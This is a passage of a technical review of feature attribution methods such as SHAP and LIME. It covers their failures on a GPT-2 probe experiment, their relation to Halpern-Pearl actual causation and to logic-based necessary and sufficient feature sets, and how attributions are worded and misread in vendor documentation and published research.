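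Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, on the internal features to predict whether a one-sentence film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to assign each feature a share in the probe's output, and averaged the shares over 2,000 sentences.

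To find a feature's actual effect, they increased its activity inside GPT-2 and measured how much more the model then favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If the attributions were good guides, features with large ones would have large effects, and positive attributions would go with shifts towards "wonderful". These are the rank correlations over the 116 features, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation:

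| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: all three attribution methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: its own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Network probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Network probe: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Network probe: simpler gradient method | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the values with an asterisk were distinguishable from zero after a correction for the number of tests. The attributions therefore predicted only weakly which features mattered, and they did not predict the direction of the output's change. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations was distinguishable from zero after the correction.

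At least for SHAP, the failure on direction came from averaging the attributions. Comparing sentence A with sentence B gives exactly the opposite marginal Shapley values to comparing B with A. The explained sentences and the reference sentences came from the same collection here, so each feature's values averaged out to zero apart from chance differences between the samples, and the sign of the average carried almost no information. The linear probe's weights did contain information about direction, but the averaging removed it.

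Attributions for single sentences avoid this problem. In a test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off one at a time and compared the effects with SHAP values for the same sentence. Among features active in the sentence, the SHAP values had an average correlation with the direction of the effect of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network. The averaged attributions did much worse, at −0.31 and −0.44. Xie and Al-Moubayed count this advantage of single-sentence attributions as one of two findings that held up. But most of the gap comes from the averages' negative correlations, and 0.14 and 0.09 are still low.

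Single-sentence attributions had no such advantage in predicting the size of the effect. Among active features, the averaged attributions did about as well for the linear probe and clearly better for the network (0.37 against 0.08). Single-sentence attributions seemed far better when inactive features were included, but only because they reflect which features are active in a sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing.

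The other finding that held up comes from a test where the right answer was partly known. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, and recorded which internal features changed. SHAP values distinguished these features from others fairly well after an addition, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.52 after a deletion.

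They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The reference sentences may also contribute. About 87% of their feature values were zero, so a feature that a deletion turns off looks ordinary by comparison.

Agreement among attribution methods, which researchers sometimes find reassuring, does not show that the probe reflects what GPT-2 does, because the methods start from the same probe and the same kind of reference. Here, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed moderately to strongly on the network probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. On the linear probe they agreed perfectly, because all three reduce to the same formula for a linear model, but their correlation with the direction of the real effects was −0.05.

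Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately used SHAP to explain the probes and the interventions to measure GPT-2. This limits what the experiment can show about SHAP, because a probe can predict sentiment from features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses its next word. For the linear probe, the SHAP values were exact, so they can't have misdescribed it. The comparison of two words is also a rough measure, since it moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions. The experiment is therefore better evidence against inferring GPT-2's behaviour from a probe's attributions than against SHAP as a description of the model it is applied to.

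## Do attributions pick out the features that were necessary or sufficient?

Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has collateral or a guarantor. In the reference population, half the people have collateral and, independently, half have a guarantor, so this lender approves three quarters of them. One applicant has both. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.125.

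Neither the collateral nor the guarantor was necessary for her approval, because the lender would have approved her with either one alone. Each was therefore sufficient. The first lender requires both a high income and a clean record, so for an approved applicant each was necessary but neither was sufficient. Each of these two features has a Shapley value of 0.375.

Here the necessary features have the larger values, but that depends on the reference. If only 1% of people had collateral and 1% had a guarantor, the second lender's applicant would get an attribution of 0.49 for each, even though neither would be any more necessary than before. If the reference is a single applicant who meets none of the conditions, each attribution is 1/2 for both lenders.

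### When the but-for test fails

Under the standard legal test of causation, a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, a high income and a clean record both caused the first lender's approval. But neither the collateral nor the guarantor caused the second lender's approval, even though the applicant got her loan because of them.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a well-known example of the same difficulty. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw wasn't necessary for the bottle to break, but we still want to call it a cause.

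Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001. It concerns actual causes, meaning causes of one particular event as opposed to general tendencies. It requires a list of variables and equations that show how each depends on the others. The fact that X = x is then an actual cause of an outcome if:

- X = x and the outcome both happened;
- there is a contingency, a way of setting some of the other variables, in which a different value of X would have prevented the outcome;
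- no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

These conditions alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, because it would have been decisive if Suzy hadn't thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for whose rock hits the bottle, and a further condition. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still happen in the contingency, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because, if Suzy doesn't throw and we reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives.

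Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the bottle still shatters without it whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

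The versions differ on the second lender. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we can imagine that the applicant has no guarantor, and the decision then depends on her collateral. The collateral is therefore a cause, and so is the guarantor by the same reasoning. Under the 2015 version, we can only keep the guarantor in place, so removing the collateral never changes the decision. Only the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this version. All three versions give the same result for the first lender, because each counts anything that passes the but-for test as a cause.

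### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the 2001 definition into a score. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we have to change before the outcome depends on the cause. For the first lender, k is 0, so income and credit record each have a responsibility of 1. For the second lender, we have to remove the guarantor before the collateral matters, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. Unlike the Shapley values, these numbers stay the same however common collateral is.

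Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. If we calculate Shapley values for the same elections, using as the reference an election in which everyone votes for the other candidate, each supporter gets 1/6 in the close election and 1/11 in the landslide.

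In the close election, the six responsibilities add up to 6, although there was only one victory. An attribution that satisfies completeness can't give the whole change in the output to each of several features, even if each was indispensable.

### The order of the checks

Actual causes can also depend on steps inside the decision process that don't show up in its outputs. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine an "Old Boys' Club Bank" that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would still have rejected her if only one of them had been different.

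Under the 2015 definition, her gender is the cause. She didn't fail a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender to male, she gets the loan. But better credit alone wouldn't have got her the loan, whatever we hold fixed.

Urbaniak and colleagues observe that SHAP tends to divide the responsibility about equally between gender and credit, and they blame this on its reliance on correlation. But the split can occur without any correlation. If half of the applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two features are independent, Alice's Shapley values are −0.125 for each feature. The first lender's applicant who failed both conditions had the same values, because this bank also has two requirements, being a man and having good credit.

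A second bank might look at credit first and consider gender only if the credit is good. It would make the same decision as the first about every applicant, but Alice's bad credit would be the actual cause of her refusal. No method that only queries a model for outputs can distinguish the two banks. Alice may not care about the difference if she only wants to know how to get a loan, but it could matter a great deal if she wants to complain about discrimination.

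Finding actual causes is also slow, because the number of possible contingencies grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore use a method called probabilistic causal impact, which samples contingencies and averages over them. In their benchmark, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. The sampling method could handle roughly 73 to 145 variables within an hour, and it identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables.

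Averaging can also give less weight to flukes. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit match next to a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another, the match falls far from the station but singes a passing squirrel, which panics and carries the flame to the pump. The match is an actual cause both times, but an average that gives little weight to freak contingencies assigns the person less responsibility in the second case. But sampling can miss a rare contingency that matters. The method also requires a full probabilistic model of how the outcome comes about, whereas SHAP requires only access to the lender's model and some reference data.

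### Sets that guarantee or reverse a decision

Logic-based explanations define necessity and sufficiency without referring to a model's inner steps. A set of features guarantees a decision if fixing those features at their actual values keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other features take. A set can reverse a decision if changing only the features in that set can lead to a different decision. In symbols, for a case x and any other input z:

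S guarantees f(x):  for every z that agrees with x on S, f(z) = f(x)

R can reverse f(x):  for some z that agrees with x outside R, f(z) ≠ f(x)

Researchers look for the smallest such sets, meaning those from which no feature can be dropped. They call the smallest guaranteeing sets abductive explanations and the smallest reversing sets contrastive explanations. Unlike a nearest-change explanation, a reversing set only names the features and doesn't give their new values. These are the sets for the two approved applicants:

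| Lender requires | Smallest guaranteeing sets | Smallest reversing sets | Responsibility of each feature | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and record | {income, record} | {income}, {record} | 1 | 0.375 |
| Collateral or guarantor | {collateral}, {guarantor} | {collateral, guarantor} | 1/2 | 0.125 |

The two rules are the same except that the guaranteeing and reversing sets are swapped. For any model, every guaranteeing set shares at least one feature with every reversing set, because otherwise we could reverse the decision without changing the features that guarantee it. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) describes how researchers use this relationship to compute one kind of set from the other.

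A complicated model may have very many such sets for a single decision, so some researchers summarise them in a score. Formal feature attribution, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues consider unbiased, is the share of the smallest guaranteeing sets that contain a given feature. Income and record score 1 each, and collateral and guarantor score 1/2 each. These scores equal the features' degrees of responsibility, but the two measures can differ. In the 11–0 election, any six votes guarantee the result, so each voter belongs to 6/11 of the smallest guaranteeing sets but has a responsibility of 1/6.

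### The case against SHAP scores

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one of the smallest guaranteeing sets. It then also belongs to at least one of the smallest reversing sets. In a series of papers, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé argue that a feature's attribution should be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. They call scores that break this rule misleading.

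By this standard, the attribution for the first lender's refused applicant with a clean record is misleading. Her low income guarantees the refusal, and a high income would reverse it. Her record is therefore irrelevant, but it has a Shapley value of +0.125.

A relevant feature can also get a SHAP score of zero. The main example in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) is a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The four inputs are equally likely, and the case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

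| Features present | Expected output | Does this set guarantee the output? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | no |
| x₁ | 1 | yes |
| x₂ | 5/4 | no |
| both | 1 | yes |

Fixing x₁ at 1 determines the output, and the output can't change unless x₁ does, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. But x₁ adds 1/4 when it comes first and subtracts 1/4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The irrelevant feature, x₂, adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

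*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a similar example with four features. The first two features together guarantee the decision, and changing either one can reverse it, as with the first lender's approved applicant. Both get a score of zero, while the two irrelevant features get −0.042 and −0.208. The outputs in these examples all jump, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) also gives a continuous model in which the relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 1/2.

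### Their alternative, and a reply

The three researchers blame the value function for these results, not the Shapley value. They keep the Shapley formula but let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the applicant the first lender refused, income likewise gets 1 and her record gets 0.

The new scores don't show whether features were necessary or sufficient, though, because they give 1/2 to each feature for both approved applicants. Létoffé and colleagues proved that calculating the scores from reversing sets gives the same result as calculating them from guaranteeing sets. One lender's guaranteeing sets are the other's reversing sets, so the scores must be equal. The difference between the two rules is visible in the sets themselves but is lost when they are averaged into scores.

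A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values correctly measure average effects. In the two-feature example, someone who knows nothing about the inputs expects an output of 3/4. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises this to 5/4, because it rules out the output of −1/2. Learning that x₁ = 1 then lowers it to 1. x₁ gets a value of zero because its effects cancel out on average, which the dummy property allows.

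The reply holds, but the examples are still a useful warning against the common assumption that a feature with a score of zero had no influence.

The choice of output also causes some of the trouble. If we explain whether the output is exactly 1, instead of how large it is, x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0 with the ordinary value function. Létoffé and colleagues tried this change on six small decision trees. The SHAP software scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases with the original outputs, and in none after the change. But the change doesn't help the first lender's refused applicant, because the lender's output is already yes or no.

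Relevance has weaknesses too. It ignores how likely the other inputs are, so a feature that matters in only one case in a million is as relevant as any other. It can also depend on inputs that never occur. With the duplicated credit report, the second report is irrelevant for the lender who reads only the first but relevant for the one who requires both to be clean. For numerical outputs, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. In the two-feature example, if outputs up to 0.5 apart count as the same, fixing x₂ at 1 also guarantees the output, so x₂ becomes relevant.

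To check whether a set of features guarantees a decision, you have to consider every possible value of the other features. For some kinds of model, this makes the new scores much harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, can therefore check only a sample of inputs. But if nobody else in the sample has exactly the same income as an applicant, her income will appear to guarantee her decision, whatever the model does.

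Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set on iris flowers. A low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency as counterfactual probabilities. For a feature value x and an outcome y, with x′ and y′ as their opposites:

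Probability of necessity = P( Y_do(x′) = y′ | x, y )

Probability of sufficiency = P( Y_do(x) = y | x′, y′ )

The first is the probability that the outcome would have been different without x, among cases that had both x and y. The second is the probability that x would have brought about y, among cases that had neither. A third, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the chance that y would happen with x and wouldn't happen without it. For the two lenders' populations, these are:

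| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (first lender) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Collateral (second lender) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

At the second lender, half of the approved people with collateral have no guarantor and would have been refused without the collateral, so its necessity is 1/2. Everyone this lender refuses lacks both features, so collateral would have been enough to get any of them approved. The first two columns show a difference between the lenders that does not appear in the alternative SHAP scores.

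LEWIS, a 2021 system by Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, turns these three probabilities into scores for black-box decisions. Users can calculate the scores for a whole population, a subgroup or one person. LEWIS takes into account that changing one feature may change others, so it needs a causal diagram as well as data. It gives a range for each score unless further assumptions hold, such as that a better value of a feature never leads to a worse decision, in which case the scores are exact.

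For a single applicant who has both collateral and a guarantor, the probability of necessity is 0 for each, so it has the same problem as the but-for test. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, object that such scores miss the joint effects of several variables. Their method starts from the actual person and outcome, then replaces the person's features one at a time with those of a randomly drawn person. Each change can affect the other variables, but everything unobserved about the actual person stays fixed. A feature's counterfactual Shapley value is the average change in the outcome from replacing that feature, taken over all orders in which the features can be replaced. The value is counted as positive when the replacement lowers the outcome.

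For the second lender, replacing the collateral alone doesn't change the decision. Replacing the guarantor as well leads to a refusal a quarter of the time, so each feature gets 0.125. This equals the feature's ordinary marginal value, and the two values always agree when the model's inputs fully determine the outcome and don't affect one another. The new method therefore adds nothing to an explanation of either lender's rule.

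Ordinary attributions and counterfactual Shapley values can differ when the outcome reveals something about the person. Suppose 91% of people would catch the flu without a flu shot. One in ten people gets the shot, which protects all but 1% of people and never causes the flu. Alice gets the shot and catches the flu anyway. Her ordinary attribution for the shot is −0.81, the difference between her 1% risk and the population's 82%. But because she caught the flu despite the shot, she must belong to the 1% whom it doesn't protect, so it made no difference to her and its counterfactual Shapley value is 0. That value is a better account of what happened to her than −0.81, which is a sensible account of her risk before the winter.

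Lee and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers of coloured handwritten digits, one of which converted the images to greyscale first. The researchers built the data themselves, so they knew which answers to expect. Every zero was white, which meant that changing its hue had no effect. Conditional Shapley values couldn't distinguish the two classifiers. Values based on interventions could, but they assigned hue some credit even for the white zeros. The counterfactual values distinguished the classifiers and were consistent with hue getting no credit for the zeros, because their calculation took into account that these particular images had no colour.

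Contributions to a counterfactual Shapley value can still cancel out. Suppose that raising x₁ by 1 directly lowers the outcome by 1, but also raises x₂ by 2, which raises the outcome by 2. The total effect is +1 and the direct effect is −1, and these average to 0, so x₁ always gets 0. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the variance of a feature's contributions along with their average. The variance would also show that the zero in the two-feature example comes from contributions that cancel.

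The larger obstacle is that data alone can't determine these counterfactuals. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and an investor bets that it will rise and makes money. The opposite bet would have lost, so the probability of necessity is 1. Now suppose a coin lands heads and an unrelated investment, which had an even chance of making money, does so. The investment would have made money on tails too, so the coin's probability of necessity is 0. But if many people repeated either case, about half would make money whichever way they bet or the coin landed, so even a randomised experiment would give the same figures for both.

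Lee and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no variables, observational data alone give no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. With a causal diagram, the data can narrow the value to a range. They estimate this range by fitting causal models that make the value as small and as large as the data allow. For the investor and the coin, the range for the probability of necessity is still 0 to 1. This uncertainty doesn't affect model-level questions, such as what the second lender would decide without the collateral.

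## What words are used for attributions, and how do readers take them?

Someone usually puts an attribution into a sentence before people receive it. The refused applicant's −0.375 for her low income might be reported to her as "your income contributed to this decision", "your income drove this decision" or "your income had a negative effect". Some of these wordings better describe what the number measures, which is the average amount by which her income changes the lender's expected output when it is added to the features already present.

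### Contribution and responsibility

"Contribution" comes closest to the formula, which averages what a feature adds to each coalition. Amazon's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* uses Shapley values to determine "the contribution that each feature made to model predictions". But the word leaves out the comparison with a reference. For the apartment priced at €300,000 against an average of €310,000, the attributions add up to −€10,000, whereas someone who took them for contributions to the price would expect them to add up to €300,000.

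The *SHAP reference* from DataRobot, a company that sells machine-learning software, has better wording. It says SHAP reveals how much each feature is responsible for a prediction "being different from the average". But the example that follows leaves out the comparison and describes how much each feature of a house "contributes to that price". The page also says in one place that the attributions add up to the model's output and in another, correctly, that they add up to the prediction minus the average training prediction.

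Even when the comparison is included, a contribution may not be in the units a reader expects. DataRobot explains that some models calculate their output on one scale and then convert it to another, and that SHAP values may be on the original scale. If a model predicts the logarithm of a price, an attribution of 0.1 multiplies the price by about 1.105. This adds about €32,000 to an apartment's price if the price based on the other features is €300,000, and about €63,000 if it is €600,000.

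Some inputs get no attribution. Insurers who use DataRobot can enter an "exposure", such as the length of a policy, which multiplies the prediction. A two-year policy could then have twice the expected claims of a one-year policy, with none of the difference attributed to any feature.

AWS also uses the word "responsible", in an example where a college can determine "how responsible each feature was" for the decision to admit or reject one student. A rejected student who hears that their test score was the feature most responsible will probably conclude that a better score would have got them in. The Shapley value doesn't support that conclusion, as the example of the applicant with a low income and a bad record showed. The Shapley value also differs from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

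AWS also makes a more technical mistake in the same documentation. It describes each combination of features as "a potential model" and says that, because training them all is impractical, its software approximates the answer with Kernel SHAP. But Kernel SHAP queries one finished model and substitutes values for the absent features. It doesn't approximate retraining, so more computing time wouldn't bring its results any closer to those of retrained models. Unlike Kernel SHAP, retraining can give credit to a feature that the finished model ignores.

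### Importance, influence and impact

The word "importance" is vaguer. An apartment of average size gets a score of 0 for size no matter how much size affects the model's output, so a buyer who reads that size had no importance may think the model ignores it. In Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature example, the feature that determined the output had a score of 0.

"Influence" has the same problem unless the writer states which change is meant. Quantitative Input Influence, the early method by Datta, Sen and Zick, does specify the change. Sarpong and Commey describe it as measuring how much an input influences an output "under specified interventions or perturbation distributions". Without that phrase, a reader can't tell whether changing a feature said to have no influence would change the output.

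DataRobot uses "Feature Impact" for two quantities. One is a feature's average absolute SHAP value, rescaled so that the top feature gets 100%. The other is how much worse the model's predictions get when the software shuffles that feature's column.

Impact scores based on SHAP values and those based on shuffling can disagree completely. Suppose a badly fitted model adds two independent features, each −1 or +1 with equal chance, while the real outcome equals the first feature alone. Every SHAP value is −1 or +1, so both features have an impact of 100%. Shuffling the first feature raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, but shuffling the second leaves it at 1, so the second feature's impact is zero. A chart headed "Feature Impact" could therefore show the second feature at 100%, for its effect on the model's output, or at zero, for the effect of shuffling it on the model's accuracy.

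The sign of an apartment's SHAP value for size shows whether its size raises or lowers its predicted price relative to the average. The apartment 10 square metres smaller than average got −€20,000 for size, even though the model predicts higher prices for larger apartments. DataRobot also says that SHAP values show "the direction of the relationship", but here the sign is the opposite of that direction.

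### Drivers and effects

In their warning about causal readings, Dillon and colleagues call discounts, advertising and bug reports the top three factors "driving the model's prediction" of renewal, although advertising and bug reports have no effect on renewal in their simulation. Later they say that advertising is correlated with features "that do drive renewal". "Drive" first refers to how the model computes its prediction and then to what makes customers renew. A manager who sees only the first chart can't tell which meaning is intended, though a careful reader can work it out.

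Dillon and colleagues also make a smaller mistake in their warning when they say that readers can see from SHAP's scatter plots what happens to a prediction when a feature's value changes. Each dot in such a plot is a different customer, placed by that customer's feature value and SHAP value, so the customers being compared may also differ in everything else.

The lender's rule shows how far this can mislead. A scatter plot of credit records would have these values:

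| Applicant's income | SHAP value of a bad record | SHAP value of a clean record | Rise in SHAP value | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | −0.375 | +0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Low | −0.125 | +0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

The plot slopes upwards for both groups, but clearing the record of an applicant with a low income would not change the model's output. When her record improves, the attribution to her income, which appears in another plot, falls by 0.25 and cancels the rise in the attribution to her record. For a model that adds up separate effects, the last two columns would be equal and the sentence about scatter plots would be right. Dillon and colleagues' model allows pairs of features to interact, so the sentence is at best approximately right for their plots.

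"Effect" is also common in medicine. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, uses LIME to explain one patient's predicted risk. A measurement from an exercise test "contributes a small positive effect", and the patient's maximum heart rate has a small negative one. These effects are coefficients in the simple model that LIME fits around the patient. The guide warns that a small change in the sampling can produce a different explanation for the same patient. "Effect" is therefore an odd word for a small coefficient, because a clinician would normally expect the effect of heart rate to stay the same when someone reruns the software.

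The guide also presents SHAP and LIME as answers to the same question, "why did this patient receive this prediction". The main difference it lists is that only SHAP values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. A writer can therefore say that a feature "accounts for part of the gap" when reporting SHAP values, but has no basis for saying so with LIME.

### Two medical papers

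Some researchers use causal language deliberately. In *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022) studied 9,504 sets of walking measurements from a regional clinic and "computed causal effect magnitudes as Shapley values". They had more justification for this wording than most, because they first drew a causal graph based on medical knowledge, with 10 groups of variables and 23 main paths. For each effect, they used the graph to determine which other variables their model had to include to remove confounding.

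If the causal graph is right, the attribution for the variable under study can defensibly be read as causal. Its marginal Shapley value averages comparisons in which only that variable changes, and each comparison then estimates a real effect. Attributions for the other variables in the same model can't be read this way, because each variable needs its own set of adjustments. Schwartz and colleagues point this out and note that reading them all causally is usually called the "Table 2 fallacy".

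"Effect magnitude" is still not quite the right name for a Shapley value. In their linear illustration, the causal effect is the coefficient β, while the Shapley value is β multiplied by how far someone is from the average. Suppose each extra degree of twist in the thigh bone turns a child's foot inwards by half a degree. A child whose twist is 20 degrees above average gets a Shapley value of 10 degrees, and a child with average twist gets 0. Yet surgery that removed a degree of twist would turn either child's foot outwards by the same half a degree.

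Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) use several words for attributions in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*. They predicted whether a cycle of fertility treatment would lead to a live birth, using data from 7,773 cycles at one hospital. They say that SHAP quantifies each feature's "contribution", that its plots show "directional effects", and that it helps clinicians understand the "underlying drivers of predictions". The abstract calls the woman's age and embryo quality "dominant predictors", and these features had the largest average absolute SHAP values, at 0.494 and 0.451.

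Calling a feature a "predictor" is a modest claim, and another test in the study supports it better than the SHAP values do. A model using only what doctors know before treatment scored 0.693 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full model, which also had information about the embryos, scored 0.761. This shows that the embryo information improves prediction, whereas a large SHAP value shows only that the model uses it.

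The name of the feature may mislead readers more than the verb. "Embryo quality" in this study has five levels, which combine quality with the number of embryos transferred. Level 3 is a single high-quality embryo, and level 4 is two embryos, only one of them high-quality. Going from 3 to 4 therefore means adding a poorer embryo, so the attribution to "embryo quality" is partly for transferring two. Fu and colleagues explain in their methods section that the levels don't grade individual embryos, but someone who reads only the ranking would have no reason to suspect this.

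*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that people read an attribution as a statement about someone's age or income, although the software computes it from whatever encoding was chosen in an earlier step. A statement such as "your age counted against you" may therefore depend on how an engineer stored the ages. In the paper's experiments, grouping numbers into ranges changed the predicted class for only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases and left accuracy almost the same, but a large majority of cases got a materially different SHAP attribution.

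### What researchers conclude from attributions

Papers that apply SHAP show how researchers interpret its attributions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) went through more than 700 business papers that cite SHAP or LIME until they had found 150 that used either method to explain a model. Of those 150, 91% used SHAP and 14% used LIME, and some used both.

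In 63 of the 150 papers (42%), the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Another 15% used wording that readers could take either way. Ragodos and colleagues collected problem sentences from a paper only if they found no sign that its researchers understood what the methods explain. Papers in top journals don't seem to have done better, since about three quarters of the 63 came from journals classed in the survey as top journals, roughly the same share as among all 150.

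Some papers made ambitious claims for SHAP. Park and Kim (2024) treated SHAP explanations as a guide to which smartphone features customers prefer. Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) used them to identify what satisfies hotel guests, so that managers could plan their services around it. Berger (2023) recommended a machine-learning model combined with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the ordinary regression economists use to estimate relationships.

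Ragodos and colleagues sorted the claims into three groups and devised a test for each:

| What the papers claimed | Typical wording | Test against a known rule |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of a relationship | Positive SHAP values indicate a "facilitative effect" | How often does the attribution have the same sign as the true effect? |
| A ranking of features | "Relative importance and associated rankings" | How well do the two rankings agree? |
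| The few features that matter most | Raising the top three "would lead to larger" outcomes | How many of the true top features does the attribution find? |

One of the ranking claims is about importance "in predicting" an outcome, which could be a fair statement about a model. A claim that raising a feature would raise the outcome is worse, because it can't be a fair statement about a model.

Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a linear approval rule. They trained a neural network on the simulated data, which reached 86% accuracy, and explained its predictions. One applicant, John, is a married 61-year-old with no late payments in the past two years. SHAP gave "Delinquency" the largest positive value and "Married" the largest negative one. Under the approval rule, late payments count against an applicant and being married counts slightly in favour.

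The two discrepancies have different causes. John has no late payments, while the average applicant has about 12, so even a perfect model would give him a positive attribution for delinquency, about +1.3 on the rule's own scale with the true coefficient. The number is fine, but the label "Delinquency: positive" reads as if late payments helped him. "No late payments: positive" would prevent this misreading. The negative value for being married is an error about the rule. The exact SHAP value for the true rule would be positive, so either the network had learned something false or the estimate was off.

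Over 100 test applicants in a simulation by Ragodos and colleagues, SHAP did no better than random numbers at finding the direction of effects or ranking them. The result for direction follows from arithmetic. As they point out, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model has the same sign as its coefficient only for people whose value for that feature is above average, which is half of them if the data are symmetric. The simulation therefore confirms that an attribution isn't a slope, which is worth knowing if 63 papers assumed otherwise, but it doesn't reveal any fault in how SHAP describes a model.

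They repeated the test on 100 more simulated data sets with between 3 and 100 independent features. With more than 20 features, SHAP had the right sign slightly less than half the time, which they call worse than guessing. The scoring may explain part of this result. The true coefficients were random whole numbers from −10 to 10, so some were zero, and the test counts an attribution to a feature with a zero coefficient as correct only if it is tiny.

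LIME's results are more informative because its coefficients are supposed to resemble slopes. Ragodos and colleagues prove that LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients under ideal conditions, if it takes enough samples and doesn't group numbers into ranges. But in the 100 data sets, LIME also found the right direction only about half the time with more than 20 features. Both methods came closer to the true rule when the network was more accurate and when the features were independent.

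A simple repair for SHAP is to divide each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. In the loan simulation, this raised the average agreement between the rankings from near 0 to about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. It also improved the directions for 10 of the 12 features in real home-loan data from Boston, where the coefficients of an earlier logistic regression were taken as the truth.

This works to the extent that the model is roughly linear, and the result becomes erratic for anyone close to the average. It also recovers something that a regression would have given directly. Even a perfect score would show only how the features relate to the outcome in the data, and Ragodos and colleagues note that such relationships aren't causal without further assumptions. A researcher who writes that raising a feature "would lead to larger" outcomes has assumed both that the model's relationships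 hold in the data and that the relationships in the data are causal. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses and then testing those by other means, which seems right.

### Why the wording stays loose

One reason may be that researchers who invent explanation methods seldom define what the methods explain. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve.

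A language model read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about them. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. With so small a sample, the real rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even a 12% error rate could change the 11% figure considerably, but the gap between 11% and 77% is large enough to remain despite such errors.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 24 of them had used feature attribution. Eighteen people chose a method for its ease of use or good documentation, 16 for its popularity, and 10 for rigorous research (people could give more than one reason). If documentation leads people to a method, loose wording in it matters more than it would in a theoretical paper.

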